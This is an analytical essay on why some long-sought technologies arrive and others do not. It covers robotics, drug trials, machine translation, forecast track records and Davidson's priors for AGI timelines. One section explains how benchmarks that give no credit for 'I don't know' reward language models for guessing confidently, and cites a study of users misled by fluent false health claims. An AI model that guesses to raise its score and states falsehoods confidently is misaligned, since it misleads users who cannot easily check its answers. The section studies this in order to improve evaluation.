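Some of Brooks's other statements are easier to check than "pathetic", which is too vague to settle the dispute. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A profitable humanoid fleet that handles varied, soft or small objects before 2035 would refute that claim. He has also said that nobody will sell a robot before 2030 that can get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter.

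The developers could support their case with tests in homes chosen by outsiders, running hundreds of trials, publishing the failures and counting every remote intervention. Brooks's case would be much weaker if the robots could work for weeks without help and adding touch data made them steadily better at handling buttons, keys and inside-out sleeves. In sewing, the equivalent evidence would be a factory that switches between shirt styles and sells the shirts at the price of imports without a subsidy.

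Brooks's view would gain support if home robots still depended on remote staff in 2029, if their success rates fell sharply whenever the object or room changed, or if companies gave up on fingers and legs and sold wheeled machines with special grippers for particular jobs.

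## What separated delivery from failure, and the warning signs

All six capabilities had eager buyers or funders, but after decades of effort only some of them work. The table counts the years from the first serious attempt to the capability's arrival, or to 2026 if it has not arrived.

| Case | Demand | Main barrier | Speed and cost of feedback | Years to arrival | What removed the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
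| Alzheimer's drugs | Very strong | Uncertain cause | Years and over a thousand patients per trial | 31 to a drug that slows decline; no effective treatment after 34 | In part, stronger antibodies and better brain scans |
| Liquid cellulosic fuel | Strong, with a market set by law | Cost and breakdowns at full scale | Years and up to hundreds of millions of dollars per plant | Not after 19 | Nothing yet |
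| Machine translation | Strong from governments, weaker from paying customers | Knowledge of the world | Slow until 2002, then hours | About 50 to a useful gist, about 70 to near-human quality in major languages | Learning from existing translations, computing power, text from the web |
| Automatic programming | Strong throughout | Incomplete specifications and enormous searches | Often seconds | 3 for FORTRAN, 57 for porting well-tested programs | Public code, language models, training against tests |
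| Driverless taxis | Strong | Rare events | Fast in simulation, hundreds of millions of miles to measure deaths | 11 | Simulation, better neural networks, cheaper lidar |
| Sewing and household robots | Strong, except where wages are low | Handling soft and varied objects | Minutes per attempt, on real machines | Not after about 40 | Nothing yet |

Demand was strong in every case in the table, so it can't explain why the outcomes differ. Spending can't explain it either, since tens of billions of dollars went into both driverless cars and Alzheimer's drugs.

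The speed of feedback explains more of the difference between delivery and failure. Progress in programming and translation became very fast once developers could try an idea and measure the result within hours, and it stayed slow in fields where each trial took years or each plant was very expensive. But quick tests were not enough by themselves. Programmers could already run a program and see it fail in 1982, yet Japan's Fifth Generation project did not come close to automatic programming, because nobody had a method that could learn from millions of such failures.

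The table also fits a simpler explanation. Translation, programming and driving all benefited from neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so they may be closer to one success than to three. The robotics case doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because robots have had both slower tests and less data.

The failures may also just be younger. Machine translation looked like a failure too in 1973, nineteen years after its first demonstration. The choice of starting date also matters. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Counted from that year, driverless taxis took 33 years instead of 11.

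### Nelson on why some know-how advances faster

The economist Richard Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, asks why people have become so much better at computing and so little better at teaching children. He accepts that demand is part of the answer, since drug companies neglect tropical diseases whose sufferers are poor. But many wants remain unmet even though meeting them would be very profitable. When he wrote, doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer, and weaker demand from patients is unlikely to explain the difference.

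Nelson observes that fast-moving technologies all seem to have a strong applied science behind them. To explain why some applied sciences are strong, he tentatively suggests that they grow up around technologies that people can experiment on. An engineer has to be able to change one thing, measure the effect reliably and get the same effect somewhere else. Wind tunnels made this possible for aircraft, and pilot plants make it possible for chemicals.

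A teaching method that works in one classroom often fails in the next, because nobody can specify exactly what the first teacher did, the pupils differ, and the lasting effects take years to appear.

His account fits cellulosic fuel well, because running a small plant on clean stalks reveals little about what tons of dirty bales will do to the machinery. It fits the port of Bun even better, because the automated tests ran the program much as users would.

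Scurvy is a harder example for Nelson. He presents the lime juice remedy as a finding precise enough to act on long before anyone could explain it, but in Mokyr's history, Europeans kept losing the remedy because they didn't know why it worked. A clear result can substitute for understanding only if people record and believe it.

### Eight warning signs

A forecaster can look for each of these signs before the outcome is known.

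| Warning sign | What to ask in advance |
|---|---|
| No working example at any cost | Has any machine or treatment done the whole job, under the stated conditions, without hidden help? |
| Unknown causes | Do specialists agree on why the last attempt failed? |
| Slow or costly tests | How long will the next decisive test take, and does a cheaper one predict its result? |
| Extreme reliability needed before the product is useful | What error rate would the first paying customer accept, and what is the rate now? |
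| Progress dependent on a discovery in another field | Which missing part can nobody on the project develop? |
| Success defined by demonstrations | Who chose the tasks, how many attempts did they make, and did they publish the failures? |
| Repeated slippage of dates | Does the predicted time remaining shrink from year to year? |
| Targets quietly narrowed | Does today's goal still match the original wording? |

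One warning sign is the lack of a working example at any price. Once something works, even at an absurd price, engineers know that at least one method exists and can spend money on improving it. Until then, they may be funding methods that can never work. No drug slowed Alzheimer's at any price for most of the period, and no robot could take over a household's chores, but Waymo had a working service in Phoenix in October 2022. This sign can mislead in both directions. Companies knew how to make cellulosic ethanol but still couldn't make it cheaply. In 2015 no computer could write substantial programs from a description, but the wait was short.

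If researchers don't know what causes a problem, they can't tell from a failure what to change. The dispute over why the first amyloid antibodies failed is the clearest example. Neural networks are an important exception. Developers can't explain in detail how a language model translates a sentence, but they have greatly improved translation because they can measure the results.

Slow tests limit how often researchers can learn from a mistake. In twenty years, a team could get about 175,000 decisive results if each took an hour, but only five if each took four years. Developers can sometimes find a quicker substitute, as Waymo did with simulation and minor crashes. The danger is that the substitute may not predict what buyers care about, as with the plaque removal used to approve aducanumab.

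Developers can't sell early versions of a product that must be extremely reliable. Drivers and households will not accept a machine that fails once a day. But readers accepted rough translations, and programmers accepted code suggestions that were often wrong, so those products earned money and attracted users before they worked well. Waymo's owner had enough money to fund it through years without revenue, but several of Waymo's rivals could not cover theirs.

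When a capability depends on an advance from another field, buyers' money mostly goes to people who can't supply it. Machine translation had to wait for the web, and medicine had to wait for germ theory. This warning sign is stronger evidence that the arrival date is uncertain than that it is far off, because a discovery elsewhere can also make a capability arrive much sooner than its own field expects, as happened with coding agents.

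Demonstrations are a poor standard because the people giving them choose the task. The 1954 translation program and Japan's automatic sewing plant both succeeded on their designers' terms, but neither gave buyers what they wanted. Successful technologies also begin with demonstrations, so a demonstration is a reason to ask for failure rates rather than to be pessimistic. Brooks, for example, rode along a freeway in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, eight years before the public could hail a driverless Waymo.

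One missed date shows that somebody misjudged the remaining work. A forecast that is always five years away is a worse sign, because it suggests the forecaster thinks several years of work have brought the goal no closer. EPA's repeated overestimates of liquid cellulosic fuel and the delays to SoftWear's T-shirt factory were warnings of this kind. Driverless cars are the main counterexample, because the industry's missed dates were a poor guide to how Waymo, its best company, would do.

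Developers can narrow a target and report success without delivering what buyers wanted. Biogas filled a quota that Congress had set with liquid fuel in mind, and "self-driving car" came to mean a taxi in certain cities. But starting with a narrow version can also be good engineering. Canada's translation system translated only weather bulletins but did it well, and Waymo has expanded city by city. A narrowed target is a warning sign if the developer doesn't admit the change or doesn't keep widening the target afterwards.

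### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, proposed three rules for predicting when research will bring rapid progress on a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology largely embodies the link between cause and effect, so it works without much depending on who uses it.
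2. People can judge its effects by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three rules and reliably prevent disease even where the health system is badly run. The teaching of reading meets none of them, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that it had improved in a century.

The third rule comes close to requiring a working example, and the second doesn't count a demonstration or a changed target as success. The first is better in one respect than the sign about unknown causes, because it requires a technology to work dependably but doesn't require anyone to be able to explain it. Smallpox vaccination met that requirement long before the germ theory, and modern translation systems meet it now.

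The rules don't cover cost, and cellulosic fuel shows why that matters. Ethanol burns the same way whoever made it, anyone can measure the output in gallons, and distilleries had a well-established process to build on. Cellulosic fuel arguably meets all three rules, but it still failed. Sarewitz and Nelson were writing about social problems, so they didn't propose this test themselves. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the original rules as a broad heuristic and suggest using them as a formal screening step in a wider process of choosing technologies.

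Nelson goes further and concludes that spending heavily on practice is "a poor bet" where understanding is weak, so governments should pay for the science first. That would have been good advice about Alzheimer's disease, but it works less well for translation, where engineers got past the barrier without waiting for linguists to produce a theory of meaning.

### Slow research and slow deployment

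In his August 2026 essay, Brooks gives research and deployment separate time scales. He thinks a new research idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer; he counts roughly 60 years for neural networks. Hype follows its own, much faster schedule. Once engineers have a solid product, mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

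Sewing robots are still at the research stage, while Waymo has a working service and now has to build, permit and maintain many more cars. Demand is a better guide to deployment than to research, as the contrast between biogas and liquid cellulosic fuel showed.

His figure for software is much less convincing. He supports it with Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, and Linux, a free version, began in 1991, but Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Microsoft sold a competing system, so the date it adopted Linux is a poor guide to when Linux spread.

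Other software has spread much faster. FORTRAN took about a year to become the main language at many computing centres, and Google Translate gained more than 500 million users in about ten years. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after releasing it.

Brooks can reasonably reply that he means businesses reorganising their work around new software, which a person who opens a chatbot does not do. Banks that still run programs from the 1970s support his point. But then the 20 years measure how slowly organisations change, and the rule does not hold for software that people can adopt without changing much else. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". But fast adoption is not new, since FORTRAN spread quickly in the 1950s.

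### When buyers can't cheaply measure what they want

Another warning sign is that buyers can't easily tell whether they are getting the quality they want, so they pay for what they can see instead. Chatbots that state falsehoods are an example. Users want true answers, but checking an answer can take as long as finding it themselves, whereas they notice at once whether it is fluent, confident and complete.

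Many of the tests that developers use have the same fault. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces some errors to facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, because they follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only that training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that constantly recurring patterns, such as grammar, don't cause these errors. This helps explain how a false answer can be well written.

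Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40. If it guesses instead, it ranks higher, with an average score of 70, but gives an average of 30 wrong answers.

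Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5, each error costs one point. The honest model in the example still scores 60, and the guesser falls to 40. Of ten popular tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench. A year later *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no such credit in the four benchmarks it analysed.

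Results from late 2026 show that the scoring method can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published rates imply that it answered about 59 percent correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Claude Fable 5.1, which gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

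Developers have still made a lot of progress. In November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and the company has since removed the easiest questions. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not the chance that a given answer is false. A model could also reach a rate of zero by refusing every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that falsehoods are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

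These figures don't solve the buyer's problem, because the questions are deliberately hard and buyers need to know how a model does on their own questions. Developers' figures can be even harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI had not published the number of questions. Independent checking takes a lot of work. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some gave outdated information or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

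Users are poor judges of whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people received false health information from a chatbot, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A warning icon alone did not reduce their trust. People became more sceptical when they clicked a button to check the answer, and nearly half of those who had the option did so.

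The sign applies to machine translation too, since a reader who needs a translation usually can't check it against the original. The sign is much weaker where someone else measures quality for the buyer, as drug regulators do with trials, or where testing takes almost no effort, as in much of programming. A forecaster can ask in advance how hard it would be for an ordinary buyer to discover one bad result, and whether anyone independent publishes the error rate.

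### How much six cases can support

Someone who already knows how six cases turned out can easily find signs that seem to predict the outcomes. If a worthless sign is as likely to be present as absent in each case, it has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes. A person who tried 50 such signs would have a 54 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. None of the nine signs here matches all six outcomes.

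The warning signs also overlap, so it is unwise to add them up as a score. For example, Alzheimer's researchers were unsure what caused the disease partly because their trials were so slow. Counting the uncertainty and the slow trials as separate signs would exaggerate the case for pessimism.

A fair test would use many more projects, including obscure ones. Raters who don't know the outcomes could judge old projects from documents of the time, although they would recognise the famous ones. Forecasters could also record the signs now for projects under way, such as household robots, and compare them with the results in ten years.

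## How often technologies that people want and pursue arrive on time

The six cases don't give a base rate because all of them are technologies that proved hard to deliver. Buyers also badly wanted mobile phones, solar panels and a cure for hepatitis C, and got all three, but a sample of only these successes would be biased the other way.

A fair count starts with a list fixed before the outcomes were clear, so that it includes the failures. It also needs a deadline and a rule for success that different people would apply in the same way. To test whether demand predicts arrival, it would also have to record how much buyers wanted each item. Counts of drugs, published forecasts and prizes each meet some of these conditions.

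### Drugs that enter human trials

The largest count, in Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018), is of drugs. They used 406,038 database entries on trials of 21,143 compounds between 2000 and 2015. Each development path was one drug tested against one disease, and it succeeded if it led to approval. A computer program traced each path from phase 1, the first trials in people. If a drug had reached phase 3 but the databases showed no phase 2 trial, the program counted phase 2 as passed. If nothing followed a completed trial for long enough (900 days after phase 3, for example), the program counted the path as abandoned.

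By this method, 13.8 percent of the drug industry's paths ended in approval. An older method estimates the pass rate at each phase from the transitions recorded in the databases, then multiplies the rates. On the same data, it gave 6.9 percent, half the first estimate.

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, applied the older method to 10,954 drug programmes from 2014 to 2023. The pass rates were 47.3 percent in phase 1, 28.0 percent in phase 2, 55.0 percent in phase 3 and 91.8 percent at regulatory review. Multiplied together, these rates give a 6.7 percent chance of passing all four stages.

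| Disease area | Approved, 2000–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | Approved, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Nervous system | 15.0% | 5.3% (neurology), 8.8% (psychiatry) |
| Autoimmune | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 25.2% (vaccines separately, 33.4%) | 8.4% |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Eyes | 32.6% | 11.2% |

The two columns don't measure a trend because their methods differ. But earlier studies using Chancellor's database found success rates of 10.4, then 9.6, then 7.9 percent, so rates probably did fall. Companies now look for signs of effectiveness in phase 1 and drop weak drugs sooner, and more of their drugs are for cancer. Roland (2026), summarising the health data company IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2026*, reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before and that development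 times matched the longest of the past decade. At small companies that used AI, 75 percent of programmes passed phase 1, a much higher share than at similar companies that didn't, but the group was small and its phase 2 results were no better.

Demand was strong for most of these drugs, since a company seldom pays for human trials of something it doesn't expect to sell. The count therefore measures how often wanted products succeed, but it doesn't isolate how much demand contributed. Cancer accounted for 42 percent of the paths that Wong and colleagues followed and had the lowest success rate. This is roughly what Pauly and Myers's argument about farmland implies, because a large market makes it worth testing weaker candidates. Knowledge seems to have helped more than demand. Trials that used a biological marker to choose patients had an overall success rate of 10.3 percent, compared with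 5.5 percent for trials that didn't, though companies may have had markers mainly for the diseases they understood best.

These rates overstate the chance that a new idea will become a drug, because they exclude every idea that failed in the laboratory. They also understate technical success, because companies abandon some drugs that might work but would sell badly. Chancellor calls a lack of market potential one of the leading reasons for stopping development.

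The chance that a treatment will arrive is also very different from the success rate per candidate. If 100 cancer drugs each had an independent 3.4 percent chance, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.966^100). But candidates for the same disease often fail for the same reason. At the 15 percent average success rate for nervous system drugs, the 244 Alzheimer's candidates tested between 2002 and 2012 should eventually have produced about 37 approvals. By the end of that period, regulators had approved one. The average included many diseases that researchers understood much better than Alzheimer's.

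### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Their list allows a fairer count of how many technologies arrive on time, because they published the predictions and their deadline 33 years ahead.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each technology forecast from "The Year 2000" on a scale from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 percent passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts. Human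 hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims that these innovations were very likely. That could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had good odds, but they were overconfident either way. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour, so anything on the main list should have had a chance above 83 percent.

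Albright sorted the items into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computers and communication had come true, compared with no more than 50 percent in any other field. He thought this was because computing already had a steady trend of rising performance and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Cheaper computers also made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it, which kept the trend going. Demand was strong for better medicine and transport as well as for better computers.

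Kahn and Wiener chose items because they looked likely, whether or not anyone would pay for them. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but unwanted. Some items therefore failed for lack of demand, and removing them would raise the success rate for wanted technologies. But choosing likely items also raises the measured success rate, because a list of everything people wanted in 1967 would have included many things that no expert expected by 2000. Vague wording adds error too, and the experts disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

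### Military forecasts for 2020

Armies plan decades ahead and have large budgets, so demand for the technologies in military forecasts is usually strong. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army technologists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use.

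The forecasts averaged 0.76. Those about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious, but the pattern matches the one Albright found and the contrast between coding agents and sewing robots.

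The 0.76 score measures the accuracy of forecasts, not the share of wanted military technologies that arrived. Some forecasts were that a technology, such as laser weapons on ground vehicles, would *not* be available, and those scored well if it didn't arrive. Kott and Perconti also discarded statements too vague to assess, and they counted a system as a success even if it wasn't affordable. Each of these choices probably makes the score higher than the arrival rate a buyer would care about. However, they also removed conditions such as "if research makes enough progress" and scored the bare prediction, which made the scoring stricter.

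Fye and colleagues (2013) found far lower success rates using a different rule. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* studied predictions that an event would happen in a particular year. A prediction succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of that year, which for a 20-year forecast means between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of predictions looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those looking further. A technology that arrived in year 10 of a 20-year forecast would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's.

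Much of the gap between 76 and 14 percent may therefore come from the difference between predicting whether something will exist by a date and predicting when it will appear. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when.

### Prizes, won and unclaimed

A technology prize offers money for reaching a written target, often by a deadline, so it meets most of the conditions for a fair test.

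| Prize | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer prize, 1959, eventually £50,000 | Fly a figure of eight under human power | Won in 1977 |
| Ansari X Prize, 1996, $10 million | Private crewed spacecraft to reach 100 km twice in two weeks, by the end of 2004 | Won in October 2004 |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004, $1 million | Driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile desert course | Best vehicle went about 7 miles; a Stanford team won $2 million on a similar course in 2005 |
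| America's Space Prize, 2004, $50 million | Private spacecraft to take five people into orbit, by January 2010 | Expired |
| Archon Genomics X Prize, 2006, $10 million | Sequence 100 human genomes in ten days | Cancelled in 2013 |
| Virgin Earth Challenge, 2007, $25 million | Commercially viable way to remove greenhouse gases from the air | Ended in 2019 with no winner |
| Google Lunar X Prize, 2007, $20 million for first place | Private rover to travel 500 metres on the Moon, at first by 2012 | Expired in 2018 after several extensions |

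These prizes are well known, so the share that teams won is not a base rate. A proper count would include every prize of a given size, with its original deadline. Famous wins are easier to find than small prizes that nobody claimed, which makes success look too common. Sponsors also tend to choose targets that seem just within reach.

An unclaimed prize may have been too small. Paul Allen, who paid for the spacecraft that won the Ansari prize, spent more than twice what the prize was worth. The Google prize offered $20 million, far less than a Moon landing costs. An Israeli team that had competed for it carried on without the money and crashed a lander on the Moon in 2019. The organisers of the genome prize, by contrast, decided it was no longer needed because commercial demand was already driving down the cost of sequencing so quickly.

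### Davidson's model, one year at a time

None of these counts covers a single large goal that a whole field has pursued for decades without success. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model for that situation in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The model's only inputs are the length and size of the effort, its lack of success so far, and the record of other ambitious projects, so it takes no account of how AI works.

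Davidson starts by treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is considered equally likely at first, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures. But researchers using this rule when starting work on AGI in 1956 would have had to expect a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

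Davidson therefore replaced the 1/2 with a much lower *first-trial probability*, *p*, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. His central value is 1/300.

A second setting, the number of *virtual successes*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Virtual successes are imaginary earlier observations that represent confidence in the starting value. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an estimate that starts at 1/100 falls after 100 failures to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one, which is convenient because a first-trial probability of 1/300 then implies an even chance of success within 299 years.

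The start date determines how many failures to count. Davidson uses 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails after *n* failures is

(1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n)

To get the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, one multiplies *m* such fractions, with *n* rising by one each time. Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves (1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p − 1 + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of arrival within *m* trials:

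m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

By the end of 2026 the field will have had 70 years without AGI. For the next ten years, with *p* = 1/300, the formula gives

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or about 2.6 percent.

Seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries isn't surprised that it hasn't succeeded yet. The start date matters little for the same reason. Counting from 2000 raises the chance of success within ten years only to 3.0 percent.

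### How money enters the model

A year when a few dozen people worked on AI seems a much smaller trial than a year when many thousands did. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total research effort to date, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

Suppose that research effort grew by 5 percent a year for 70 years and will grow by 20 percent a year for the next ten (both figures are invented). A year of 5 percent growth contains about 4.9 increases of 1 percent, and a year of 20 percent growth contains about 18.3. The next ten years therefore contain as many trials as 37 of the earlier years. If the first-trial probability is set so that an earlier year counts for as much as before, the chance of arrival becomes

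37 / (299 + 70 + 37), or about 9 percent.

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted research effort and 15 percent when he counted computing power. For the last figure, he also gave half the weight to a later start date. He combined the methods, allowed a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other settings he considered plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

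Demand enters the model through these inputs. Investors who expect a large market pay for more researchers and computers, which allows more trials each year. But the number of trials depends on how fast the inputs grow, so a very large budget that has stopped growing adds few trials. A doubling contains about 70 increases of 1 percent, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

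The model also assumes that each 1 percent increase has the same chance of success. This is close to assuming that effort removes the barrier, which is the third step of the demand inference. Japan's Fifth Generation project greatly increased the effort put into automatic programming without bringing it noticeably closer. A forecaster who measures trials by money or computing power therefore needs separate evidence that adding more money or computing power helps.

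### Is the starting probability arbitrary?

Critics can object that the answer depends mostly on a number nobody can measure. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 70 years of failure, first by counting years and then by using the invented growth rates above.

| First-trial probability | Counting years | Counting fast-growing effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 24% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 18% |
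| 1/300 | 2.6% | 9% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

Davidson agrees that the first-trial probability is the most important input and calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. He derived it from four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He adjusts for the missing failures and suggests 1/300 as a conservative value and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
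- **Transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020.** If there are ten of these and fewer than one is likely to arrive per decade, the chance for each must be low, probably below 1/100.
- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** He assumes there have been two in history, which suggests a limit of about 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts found that about one in 170 unsolved conjectures was solved each year.

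He considers the first class the most relevant. The mathematical class has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant. He responds to the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that several weak arguments together can still rule out extreme values. He thinks it would be hard to justify a value above 1/50 or below 1/3,000. A forecaster who gives AGI almost no chance of arriving soon must either have expected, before research began, that it would take many centuries, or have other evidence.

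This reply is reasonable, but the choice of reference classes is still disputable. Davidson's reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. People wanted these for centuries and some worked hard on them without success, so including them would lower the estimate. A defender of the higher figure can answer that alchemists had no sound theory, while AI researchers have working machines. That is a good answer, but it selects the class by the state of the technical barrier rather than by demand. Strong demand alone defines a poor reference class because it groups gold-making with the telephone.

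A forecaster should choose several classes before doing the calculation and report the result for each. It also helps to distrust any single idea that seems to settle every case. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that those who applied a few big ideas to everything generally predicted poorly, even when the ideas were correct.

### Does it matter that the model ignores progress?

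The other main objection is that the model ignores how capable the latest machines are, which is the evidence most people would look at first. Davidson lists this as a weakness and wrote in 2021 that the model's near-term figures were too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. When a technology is close, the same omission makes the figures too low. Suppose that in 2015 someone had applied the yearly formula to having computers port large, well-tested programs, counting from the first theorem-proving work in 1969 and using a first-trial probability of 1/100. The formula would have given about a 7 percent chance of success by 2026. One surprise doesn't refute a forecast of 7 percent, but the formula could not take account of Codex's results in 2021.

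Davidson answers that the model is meant as a starting point, which a forecaster should adjust for other evidence. If a sign of progress is ten times as likely to appear when arrival is less than ten years away as when it isn't, seeing that sign raises a starting estimate of 2.6 percent to about 21 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly describes the model as less useful for its specific results than for checking more detailed models, which may all share the same mistake. Forecasters who make these adjustments risk counting evidence twice. Rapid growth in computing power may have caused the visible progress, so a forecaster who has already raised the estimate for one should raise it less for the other.

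The assumption of a constant chance per trial matters less than it seems to. Real projects usually have to complete several steps in order, so early success is almost impossible. Davidson compared his model with one that required a sequence of steps, and after a few decades their estimates of the chance of success on the next trial were within a factor of two of each other. In the model with steps, the number remaining was unknown, so the estimate had to include the possibility that only one was left.

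### Ranges for "ever" and "within ten years"

Davidson's formula can't estimate whether a technology will ever arrive. As *m* grows, the probability it gives approaches 100 percent for any first-trial probability, because the model assumes that success is possible. The chance that a technology ever arrives therefore depends on how likely it is that the technology is impossible or that people give up first. Davidson started with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible in his central estimate and a 20 percent chance in his most cautious one.

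About 45 percent of the technologies on the Kahn and Wiener list arrived within 33 years, and others could still follow. This suggests a rough lower limit on how many technologies that informed people consider feasible will eventually arrive. If a serious field keeps pursuing such a technology, a forecaster can defend a probability anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent that it will ever arrive. The range is a judgment, because no count can run long enough to measure how many technologies eventually arrive. The lower end should be much lower if nobody knows whether the technology is physically possible.

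If people have pursued a hard capability for decades without a working example, a forecaster can defend a probability of roughly 1 to 20 percent that it will arrive within ten years. The low end comes from treating each year as one trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. The high end requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and effort that is growing several times faster than before. Strong demand alone does not justify an estimate nearer the high end, because people already wanted most of the technologies behind these figures.

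Less ambitious technologies arrive on time more often. Of the forecasts Fye and colleagues studied that covered ten years or less, 38 to 39 percent came true close to the predicted date. The range for hard capabilities is also too low once someone has a working example, as Waymo did in Phoenix in 2020.

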